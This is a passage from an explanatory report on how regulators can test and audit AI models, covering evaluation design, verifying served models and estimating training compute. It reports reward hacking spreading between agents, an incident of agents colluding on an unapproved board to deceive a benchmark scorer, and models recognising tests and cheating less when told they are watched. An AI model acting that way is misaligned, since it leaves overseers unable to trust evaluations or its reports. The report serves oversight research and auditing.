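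With only 25 scenarios, the result depends heavily on which scenarios are chosen. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does an agent that cheats 4% of the time in all of them. Running each scenario more times would distinguish these two agents, but it wouldn't show how either behaves in a new scenario. On peralice's benchmark, which consists largely of tasks designed to tempt a model into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Gray Swan found that the two models cheated at about the same rate. Both results may be right, since each measures cheating on a different set of tasks.

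Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes the scores harder for developers to inflate, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the scenarios are fair. Faisal reports that the company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Testing through an app or an API

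Sending prompts through an API is quicker than typing them into an app, but the results may not hold for the app. In 2024 about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts used APIs to put common election questions to five leading models. They rated half of the answers inaccurate, but acknowledge in their account in the Las Vegas Sun that APIs don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots.

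A developer may reject a bad result of this kind because some of its app's safeguards don't operate in the API. The tester can settle the dispute by sending the same questions through both the app and the API in the same week and comparing the replies question by question. If the app does much better, the API result understates the app's performance, although it still matters to anyone whose software uses the API. If the two perform similarly, the missing safeguards don't explain the errors. The comparison doesn't show whether either one runs the model the developer says it does.

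### Why test prompts differ from real questions

Even a test of the right product can give the wrong rate, because testers don't write like the public. Their prompts tend to be complete, correctly spelled and limited to one question. A real voter might ask about a deadline halfway through a conversation about moving house, get the name of the county wrong and assume that last year's rules still apply. The chatbot may also have information about this voter that it doesn't have about a tester. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that researchers are studying how answers differ between people and think it is too early to draw conclusions about systematic bias.

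A chatbot's error rate in a test also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of ordinary questions wrong and 20% of adversarial ones. In a test like ISD's, where a quarter of the prompts are adversarial, its error rate would be 6.5%. If only one in a hundred of the public's questions is adversarial, the rate in public use would be 2.2%. The test is still useful for finding weaknesses, but the tester should report the two rates separately so that readers can weight them themselves.

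When testing for misuse, a regulator worried about terrorists needs to imitate the most skilled and persistent people rather than the average user. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to get past models' safeguards. By its figures for one set of 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, so an average over all participants will understate what the most skilled can do.

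Testing agents one at a time would also miss cheating that spreads between them, and agents increasingly work in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% followed, and even when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

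Faisal reports a similar case outside an experiment on teamwork. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, and they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the process.

### Models that recognise a test

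A more realistic test might still fail if the model can detect that it is a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In a 2025 study, Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, which measures how well a detector separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and the highest score on agents' transcripts was 0.95.

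*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and tests. It used 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each of 12 models up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure the model. AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. A score of 0.89 means the model has an 89% chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

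These scores depend on how researchers build the comparison. Li and colleagues found that every model they checked rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, whoever the user was. Which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Asking a model outright whether a conversation is a test probably overstates what it would detect unprompted, if it answers honestly. But counting only the cases in which a model mentions a test in its written reasoning understates how often models recognise tests, since they may do so without writing it down.

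It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got better safety scores. That could be partly a coincidence, because a crude request for bomb instructions both looks like a test and invites a refusal. Other researchers have altered a model's internal representation of being tested and found that its compliance with harmful requests changed. This is much better evidence of a causal effect, but such experiments require access to the model's internals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a contrary 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

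One simple black-box experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. peralice did this with a task on which Claude models often cheat, adding one line to the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.1's cheating rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%, but Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but the fall is too large to ignore. It may also understate the difference between tests and real use. If Fable 5.2 already treated some of the runs without the added line as tests, its cheating rate in the other runs would be higher than 34%.

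*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 that used tools for reading the model's internal states. The auditing system judged that in 43% of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers don't know how far to adjust the safety results, or even in which direction. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

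Suppose a model gives harmful advice 1% of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 10% of the time when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88. A regulator will measure a harmful advice rate of 2.8%, while the rate in real conversations is 8.2%. Running more tests would only make the regulator more confident in the 2.8% figure. The rule of three has the same weakness, because its limit applies only to conversations that resemble those in the test, including in how they look to the model.

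*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to say whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. The evaluator was probably right to decline, but a regulator sometimes has to make a decision.

To make tests more realistic, OpenAI researchers have proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the new model write another. The prompt is then genuine, although earlier replies in the conversation still come from a different model. Outsiders can do the same if they have real conversations.

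### Finding out what models tell real users

Li and colleagues used real conversations from public collections such as ShareChat and WildBench, and from DataClaw, a tool that lets programmers publish their histories with coding agents. They warn that these conversations are unlikely to match any one company's traffic. People publish conversations they find useful, funny or alarming, and programmers publish far more than most. The collections are therefore a good source of realistic prompts but a poor basis for estimating how often a model behaves in a particular way.

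Public complaints can also alert regulators to problems that their own testers hadn't thought of. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier sorted them by type and severity, and rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The largest category is overeagerness, with 1,566 reports, while reward hacking, the subject of many benchmarks, has 217. Nobody has verified the reports, and there is no count of the tasks that went well, so regulators can't calculate a failure rate from them.

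Developers have the best data and sometimes publish figures from it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was over a million people a week. No outside test could have produced this number. But OpenAI chose the definition, built the classifier and decided to publish the estimate, and outsiders had no sample of conversations to check it against.

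A court can force a company to hand over such a sample. The New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement, and they wanted logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their work. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give them a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of the conversations were irrelevant to the case, and offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

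The argument about searching matters beyond copyright. If OpenAI handed over only conversations it had picked out for mentioning the plaintiffs' articles, the plaintiffs could prove that ChatGPT copied the articles but not how often, because calculating a rate also requires the other conversations. They would also have to rely on OpenAI's search, whereas with the full random sample they can search for themselves. A type of reply that occurs once in 100,000 conversations should appear about 200 times in a sample of 20 million. If a type of reply never appears in that sample, the rule of three puts its rate below about one in seven million.

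The logs are of limited use to a regulator. The court's confidentiality rules restrict them to the lawsuit, so an election authority can't search them for wrong polling dates. They also predate every ChatGPT model now in use. Even with names removed, people may recognise someone they know from a conversation about that person's illness or marriage, so OpenAI's privacy objection deserved consideration, although the court rejected it. Still, the order shows that a company can draw a random sample of real conversations and give it to hostile outsiders under supervision.

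### Does testing need a theory?

A more fundamental objection is that no test of today's AI models can support regulation, however realistic the prompts. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that safety tests work for other products because a causal theory connects the test to what happens later. For example, force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30. Drug regulators use biology and chemistry to work out which differences between patients matter, such as weight, and therefore whom to include in a trial.

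Deep learning, the technique behind all current chatbots, offers no such theory. Training adjusts billions of weights to pick up any pattern that improves performance, and some of those patterns are coincidences in the training data. Stanovsky and colleagues mention one model that tended to answer yes to any question containing "Do you see a", and another that classified all sports pictures as tennis. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a set of safe and dangerous requests. If every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help", a toy that refuses any sentence with that word will pass. It will then explain how to build a bomb to a child who asks without saying "help". They conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour.

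This conclusion is too strong, because random sampling doesn't need a causal theory. If a regulator draws 3,000 conversations at random from real use and the toy handles them all correctly, its failure rate in that kind of use is probably below 0.1%, whether it understands danger or just looks for the word "help". Medicine routinely relies on this kind of evidence. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without agreeing on how they work, because they had good evidence of what usually happened to patients. A good theory also isn't enough to make a test trustworthy. Engineers understood diesel engines well when Volkswagen sold cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

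Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They point out that developers keep modifying their models until they pass, which fits the models to the quirks of the benchmark even when its questions are secret. That is a good reason not to reuse tests, but it doesn't apply to a fresh sample drawn after the developer has finished changing the model.

The reply depends on three conditions that outsiders can rarely meet: the sample has to come from real use, future use has to resemble it, and the model must not behave differently when it notices a test. Before release there is no real use to sample. Benchmark results can also be a poor guide to performance on other kinds of task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead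 Epoch's index of benchmark results.

So the objection succeeds against a certificate of safety issued before release. It is weakest against monitoring after release, when a regulator with a random sample of conversations could estimate many failure rates without knowing their causes. Sampling won't help much with a failure that would be catastrophic even once in a billion conversations. Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval of every AI decision in high-risk uses, such as medical devices and border control, and warning labels elsewhere. They recognise that the human may come to approve decisions without checking them. Regulators would therefore have to test the person and the model together, ideally by slipping known errors into the ordinary workload and counting how many the person catches.

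## Confirming that the model tested is the model people use

Even a fair test on many realistic prompts can mislead a regulator, because the model tested may not be the one the public uses. The company may have changed the model since the test, or it may run several versions at once.

### How the served model can differ

Companies can save money by serving a model that is cheaper to run than the one tested. They can quantise the model, which means storing each weight less precisely (in 4 bits instead of 16, for example) so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. They can also send some requests to a smaller model, perhaps only at busy times. Neither change is necessarily dishonest, but safety results for the original model may no longer apply.

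Other changes are accidents. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing the most likely next word-pieces, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in replies to English prompts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt. A company can also keep the same weights and change the filters around them, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

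UK AISI treats a significant model update, or a new feature such as web search, as a reason to test again. But a regulator can only do this if it finds out about the change. Chauvin and colleagues note that after an initial assessment, regulators assume that the API will keep serving the same model.

A company that recognises an auditor's requests can handle them differently. It might send familiar benchmark questions to the full model and everything else to a cheaper one. Outsiders therefore need a way to check which model produced an answer.

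### Comparing an API with a reference copy

If the developer has published a model's weights, an auditor can run a reference copy and compare its replies with those from a company's API. Since replies vary at random, the auditor has to decide whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early method for this. They asked each model to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and collected about ten replies to each. They then compared pairs of replies to the same prompt, counting the positions at which both had the same word-piece. From these counts they calculated a distance:

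distance = average match within the reference replies + average match within the API replies − 2 × average match between the two sets

Suppose two replies from the reference copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the API, but a reply from the reference copy matches one from the API at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It would be close to zero if both sets of replies came from the same model. The team repeatedly compared the reference model with itself to find out how large a distance chance can produce.

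In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation, about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints, each of which was one of four Meta Llama models offered by one of nine companies through its API. Eleven of the endpoints did not match the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang is a co-founder of that company, but the team did not share the work with any of the companies before publishing it.

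A mismatch shows that something changed the text, but not what or why. The cause might be a cheaper model, a hidden system prompt or a programming error.

The test also fails if a company substitutes another model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed replies from a large Llama model with replies from a quantised version. When the quantised version supplied 20% of the replies, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest company. This happens because the distance the test measures shrinks with the square of the substituted share. Replacing 20% of the replies produces only 4% of the distance that replacing all of them would, and replacing 10% produces 1%.

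Simpler methods did no better. Software trained to recognise each model's style was correct only about half the time when distinguishing quantised models from the originals. Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family and developer, and a system prompt could make it give a false answer.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with partial substitution by looking for individual replies that don't fit. The auditor runs the reference copy over each reply and measures how surprising each word-piece is, given the probabilities the model assigned. The score for the whole reply is:

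*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A typical reply from the right model scores around 0, and few score above 3. But honest companies use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. So the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores average about 0, then counts the replies that score above 3. The endpoint fails if there are more of these than any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce.

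The method wrongly flagged honest companies at most 6.9% of the time on any of 26 real endpoints. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, had no power to detect substitution in the settings where the team compared them. But when an older version of the Qwen model from the developer's own platform answered 10% of realistic requests, *API-TAIL* never detected it, even with 400 requests. A pass is therefore weak evidence of honesty, especially when the likely substitute is closely related to the advertised model.

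Substitution also affects the research that regulators read. Some researchers use unofficial resellers because OpenAI or Google is too expensive or doesn't sell to their country. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a check that compares a model's answers with those of known models. On one set of medical questions, Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84%, but the resellers' versions scored about 37%. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with some other model suggests substitution but doesn't prove it, or show that anyone meant to deceive. Still, a regulator that relies on a published safety result should ask which service the researchers used.

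### When outsiders have no reference copy

These comparisons were possible because anyone can download Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The weights of leading models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are secret, so outsiders have no independent copy to compare the API with. They can still compare the API's current outputs with its earlier ones.

Chauvin and colleagues check whether a model has changed by sending it a single letter, "x", and asking for one word-piece, along with the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the team averages them over many requests and looks for a change in the averages. In experiments on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. An hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

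The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved models with published weights. The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply. Two others declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from the companies, nobody can tell how many of the 37 changes came from new weights and how many came from new chips or software.

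Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, returned these probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that uses only the model's replies.

Change detection is a cheap way to learn when to repeat an expensive test, but it can't show that the API was serving the right model to begin with. It may also miss changes that affect only certain requests. For example, if a developer removes a filter on questions about biological weapons, the reply to a test prompt like "x" will probably stay the same.

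### Recomputing a model's answers

An auditor who has the weights can go beyond comparing averages and check whether those weights would have produced a particular reply. The obvious method, rerunning the prompt with the randomness turned off and looking for an exact match, rarely works. Cai and colleagues tried it with 100 prompts on two small models, and the replies from commercial APIs never exactly matched their own.

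The problem is that rounding can make the same model give different replies to the same prompt. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can give a slightly different result from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the type of chip and on how many other users' requests it is processing at the same time. The difference is usually too small to matter, but occasionally it changes which of two almost equally likely word-pieces comes next, and the rest of the reply then differs too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model, with the randomness turned off, produced 80 different replies.

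Companies can make a model's outputs repeatable by fixing the order of its calculations. In a test described in *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip matched exactly. Small differences remained between chip types, so the auditor needs the same type of chip as the company. Fixing the order also slows the model down. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, this is because chips gain much of their speed by dividing up the work in whatever way is most efficient at the time.

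The alternative is to allow for the rounding. *DiFR* describes a method that relies on the seed, the starting value for the formula that generates a computer's random numbers. To choose a word-piece, the software typically scores each candidate by its probability, adds a random number to each score, and takes the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers, feed the company's whole reply into the reference copy, and work out which word-piece that copy would have chosen at each position. Because the auditor always continues from the company's text, one different choice doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison.

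When the company is honest, more than 98% of the word-pieces match, and most mismatches occur where the model's top choices were nearly tied. A quantised model produces more mismatches that are not near ties. Karvonen and colleagues could detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly (an AUROC above 0.999) from 300 word-pieces. If the company also supplies a compressed record of the model's activations, two word-pieces are enough. But the activations alone don't show that the model wrote the text, because a company could produce the text another way and then run it through the model.

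Auditors can check a random sample of replies instead of all of them. If 300 replies all pass, and each is long enough to reveal a substituted model, then by the rule of three auditors can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of replies came from a substitute. The sample should come from real users or from accounts the company can't identify. Otherwise, the company could make sure that auditors see only replies from the model it claims to use.

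If a model's weights are secret, someone trustworthy has to hold them. A regulator could send an auditor to run the model on the developer's premises, or require a copy of the weights in a secure facility. The regulator would also need the random seeds used to generate the outputs, which companies don't normally share. An auditor can avoid needing the seeds by turning off the randomness, but a company could then use the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for everyone else.

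### Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

Cryptography and special chips can provide stronger evidence, although each method leaves the regulator trusting someone.

| Evidence | What it shows | Whom one must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the weights | The company has fixed on one set of weights and can't later pass off another as the same | The company, to use those weights |
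| Recomputed sample of replies | The replies fit the reference weights, allowing for rounding | Whoever holds the reference copy and whoever chose the sample |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this output from this input | Whoever designed and programmed the proof system |
| Attestation by secure hardware | A particular chip loaded particular software and weights | The chip maker, and whoever inspected the software |

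A commitment is a short code computed from the weights. Changing even one weight produces a different code, and nobody can work out the weights from the code. A regulator could record the code on the day of a safety test and ask for it again a year later. This takes little effort, but the company could store the tested weights and serve a different model, so a commitment is mainly useful alongside the other methods.

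A zero-knowledge proof links a commitment to an actual answer. The company writes the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and proves, without revealing any numbers, that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes one of the main techniques, called sumcheck, which verifies the large sums that a model's calculations largely consist of. Suppose the company claims that about a million numbers add up to a certain total. Instead of adding them up, the verifier sends the company a random challenge, and the company's answer reduces the claim to one about half as many numbers. After 20 rounds, only one number is left to check, and a false total will almost certainly have led to a contradiction.

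Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. According to Xia and colleagues, zkLLM takes more than 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 word-pieces. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days for a reply of about that length, but this assumes a separate proof for every word-piece, whereas newer systems prove the whole reply at once. One of these, DeepProve, proves 86 word-pieces a minute on a model with only 270 million weights. The maker of Attestable reports the fastest figure, 53 word-pieces a second for the 31-billion-weight version of Gemma 4, which is fast enough for a live chatbot. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and nobody has yet shown comparable speeds for them.

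Researchers are also looking for faster methods. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many computers can share the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the company commit to all of the model's intermediate numbers and then reveal a small selection for checking. For a 7-billion-weight Llama model, the commitment takes 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by zkLLM. But checking only a selection can miss errors elsewhere, and each check reveals a few of the weights, which developers who keep their models secret may not accept.

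Secure hardware is currently the most practical option. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The chip measures the software and weights it has loaded and signs a statement of the result, called an attestation. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way and found that a busy server's output per second fell by less than 3%, though users waited 16% longer for the first piece of text. The signature is useful only if someone has inspected the software and knows which measurement to expect. A flaw in the chip or a dishonest manufacturer would also undermine it.

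None of these methods automatically covers the whole product. A proof that certain weights produced a certain output doesn't show whether a filter replaced that output or whether a hidden system prompt was part of the input, unless the proof covers those steps too. The public's answers also have to come with the same evidence as the auditor's, because attestations sent only to the auditor show only that the auditor got the right model.

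### Hiding the questions that count

A company that knows which questions belong to an audit can change its model's answers to only those questions, much as Meta removed the ads that Japanese regulators were likely to find. Goyal and colleagues found that the model's predictions alone don't reveal the change. Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the company must answer without knowing which questions are part of the audit.

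The main example is a model that gives yes-or-no answers, such as one that approves loans. The auditor compares the share of applicants approved in two groups, and the model fails if the difference is above a set tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.10, the true difference is 0.11, and the auditor asks about 200 applicants from each group. Each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so the company can hide the excess of 0.01 by changing two answers. In general, it has to change at least the excess multiplied by the size of the smaller group, rounded up. If the smaller group had only 40 applicants, one changed answer would be enough.

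To catch such changes, the auditor includes some check questions to which it already knows the model's real answers, for example because it asked them earlier through the public service. If the company changes *m* of the *n* answers and there are *k* check questions, the chance of catching at least one change is:

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

Here *q* is the probability that the company can't tell a check question from the others. With 20 check questions that the company can't recognise (*q* = 1), the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching two changes among 400 answers, so if a few changes are enough to change the audit's result, the company will usually get away with them. The chance of detection rises to about 64% for 20 changes, which would hide an excess of 0.10.

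In the oblivious audit, the company and the auditor agree on a larger set of questions, say 2,000. The company answers them all and commits to its answers so it can't change them later. The auditor then picks 400 questions at random and collects their answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic way to look up an entry without revealing which one. In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position of the answer it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The company multiplies its table of answers by this list, which it can't read, and returns a result that only the auditor can decrypt. Even with a 128-megabyte table, this takes about 28 milliseconds per question.

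With 1,000 applicants in each group, the company has to change 10 answers instead of two to remove the excess of 0.01 from the whole set. This alone doesn't help the auditor, because 10 in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400, so each check question is no more likely to expose a change.

The auditor has an advantage because the company can't predict the random draw. If the company reduces the difference in the full set to exactly 0.10, the random 400 will still show a larger difference about half the time, and the company will fail. To be 95% sure of passing when the model approves about half of all applicants, the company has to reduce the difference to about 0.03, which takes roughly 84 changes. The auditor's 20 check questions would catch these changes about 58% of the time, instead of 10%.

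Godinot and colleagues also simulated audits on data about credit, reoffending and hate speech. Their protocol roughly doubled the chance of detection. With 50 check questions, it detected manipulation involving racial disparities in the COMPAS reoffending data 90% of the time, up from 68%. For the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the set, the chance rose from 1.5% to 3%, which is still too low to be a deterrent.

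These results probably overstate how well the protocol works. In the ordinary audit, the simulated company hid half of its disparity. In the oblivious audit, it removed the entire disparity, because the paper's formula for a safe margin required at least that much in all seven settings. This difference accounts for most of the doubling. The formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, but a company might pass with fewer.

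The protocol also can't prevent a company from behaving well on the whole agreed set and badly elsewhere. The set therefore has to resemble the model's real work, and it should be large enough that answering honestly is easier than doctoring the answers.

### Why open-ended text is harder

A chatbot's replies are harder to audit in this way than loan decisions. The calculations above depend on knowing how far one changed answer can move the result. This is easy to work out for a yes-or-no decision, but a company can alter a paragraph of advice in many ways, such as removing a dangerous detail or adding a warning, and the effect on the result depends on who grades the reply.

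Check questions also work less well for chatbots. If a loan model approves an applicant through the public service and rejects the same applicant in the audit, something has changed. But a chatbot can give two different replies to the same prompt even if the company has changed nothing. If a prompt draws a harmful reply 30% of the time, there is a 21% chance that the public reply will be harmful and the audit reply harmless. The auditor could remove this randomness by fixing the seed, but would then have to deal with rounding differences and would probably need the weights. An agreed list of prompts also prevents the auditor from asking follow-up questions, which may be how a real user gets a harmful answer.

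For text, a regulator can instead compare rates of harmful replies. It could send 400 prompts through the official audit channel and the same 400 through ordinary accounts that the company can't trace to it. If graders who don't know which channel each reply came from find 12 harmful replies in the first set and 32 in the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This test requires no cryptography or cooperation from the company, but it wouldn't expose a company that had changed only two of the 400 replies.

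## Checking how a model was trained

A regulator can confirm that the public uses the model it tested and still know almost nothing about how the developer made it. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so the regulator may need to know how much the developer used. It may need to know about the training data, in case the developer used pirated books or private medical records. It may also want to know which behaviour the developer rewarded in post-training, and what went wrong during training. For example, a faulty scoring program might have given the model full marks for cheating, and the developer might not have noticed for a week.

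A model's finished weights reveal little about how it was trained. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that the training data, its order and the training settings almost completely determine the weights. But nobody can work backwards from the weights to recover them, because training adjusts each weight many thousands of times and the final value doesn't show which texts caused which adjustments.

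### Estimating the computing power

Computing power is the easiest of these to estimate, because a simple formula gives the approximate number of operations needed to train a language model:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token (word-piece) it reads in training, a model performs about two operations per parameter, or weight (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That exceeds 10^25, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra legal duties.

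The hardware provides a second estimate. Suppose the developer used 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, but averages only 40% of that because it spends much of its time waiting for data. The total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

The two estimates are close, and the conclusion doesn't require them to be very precise. This model would fall below the threshold only if the developer had used fewer than 4.2 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. But the agreement between the estimates is meaningful only if the numbers come from different sources, because a developer that supplies all of them can easily make them match.

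| Input | What an outsider may be able to observe | What the developer could misstate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact number, if the developer publishes them | The size of a secret model, which its price and speed only hint at |
| Training tokens | The rough size of any public datasets used | The total, and how often the model read each text |
| Chips | Purchases, cloud bills, buildings and electricity use | How many of the chips worked on this model |
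| Speed | The manufacturer's specification | How much of that speed the chips achieved |
| Time | The release dates of this model and the previous one | When training began and ended |

Even for a published model, the formula should count only the weights used for each token, which in many large models are only part of the total. If the 400-billion-weight model used only 40 billion weights for each token, its training would have taken 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

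Cloud companies are a useful independent source because they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates these records as usable today, but they don't cover a developer's own chips or show the total for a customer that uses several cloud companies. Electricity use is harder to hide. Including their servers and cooling, 10,000 H100s might use about 340,000 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with about 3,600 a day for training BLOOM, an older open model. But a power meter alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

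In practice, regulators rely on what developers tell them. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. Ansari compared the approaches of the EU, the United States and the UK and found that none had an independent technical way to check the reported figures.

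### Later training stages and borrowed outputs

The formula works best for pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training on it takes about six. If the 400-billion-weight model writes 3 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on a third of them, that adds 4.8 × 10^24 operations, or 13% of the pre-training total. An outsider who knew only how much text the developer had collected would leave out these operations. An extra 13% would raise a model's total from 9 × 10^24 operations to just over the threshold.

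A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one, called the teacher. Training a 40-billion-weight model on 5 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about an eighth of the threshold, yet the model may acquire many of the abilities of a teacher that took 30 times as much. Rule-makers must decide whether the teacher's training should count toward the threshold, but an outsider can count it only after finding out that there was a teacher. A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have trained on ChatGPT's answers, or only on web pages that quote them.

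Ansari lists other ways to make a model more capable without crossing a threshold. A company can fine-tune a model someone else trained, or run its own model for longer on each answer. A training total below the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

### Rerunning parts of the training

An auditor could check a developer's whole account of how it trained a model by repeating the training. But *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Repeating only a sample of the training would take less.

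Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 to help a company prove that it owned a model, since only the company that trained it should have the intermediate checkpoints. The developer saves these checkpoints and records which data it used between them. An auditor then chooses one segment of the training, loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

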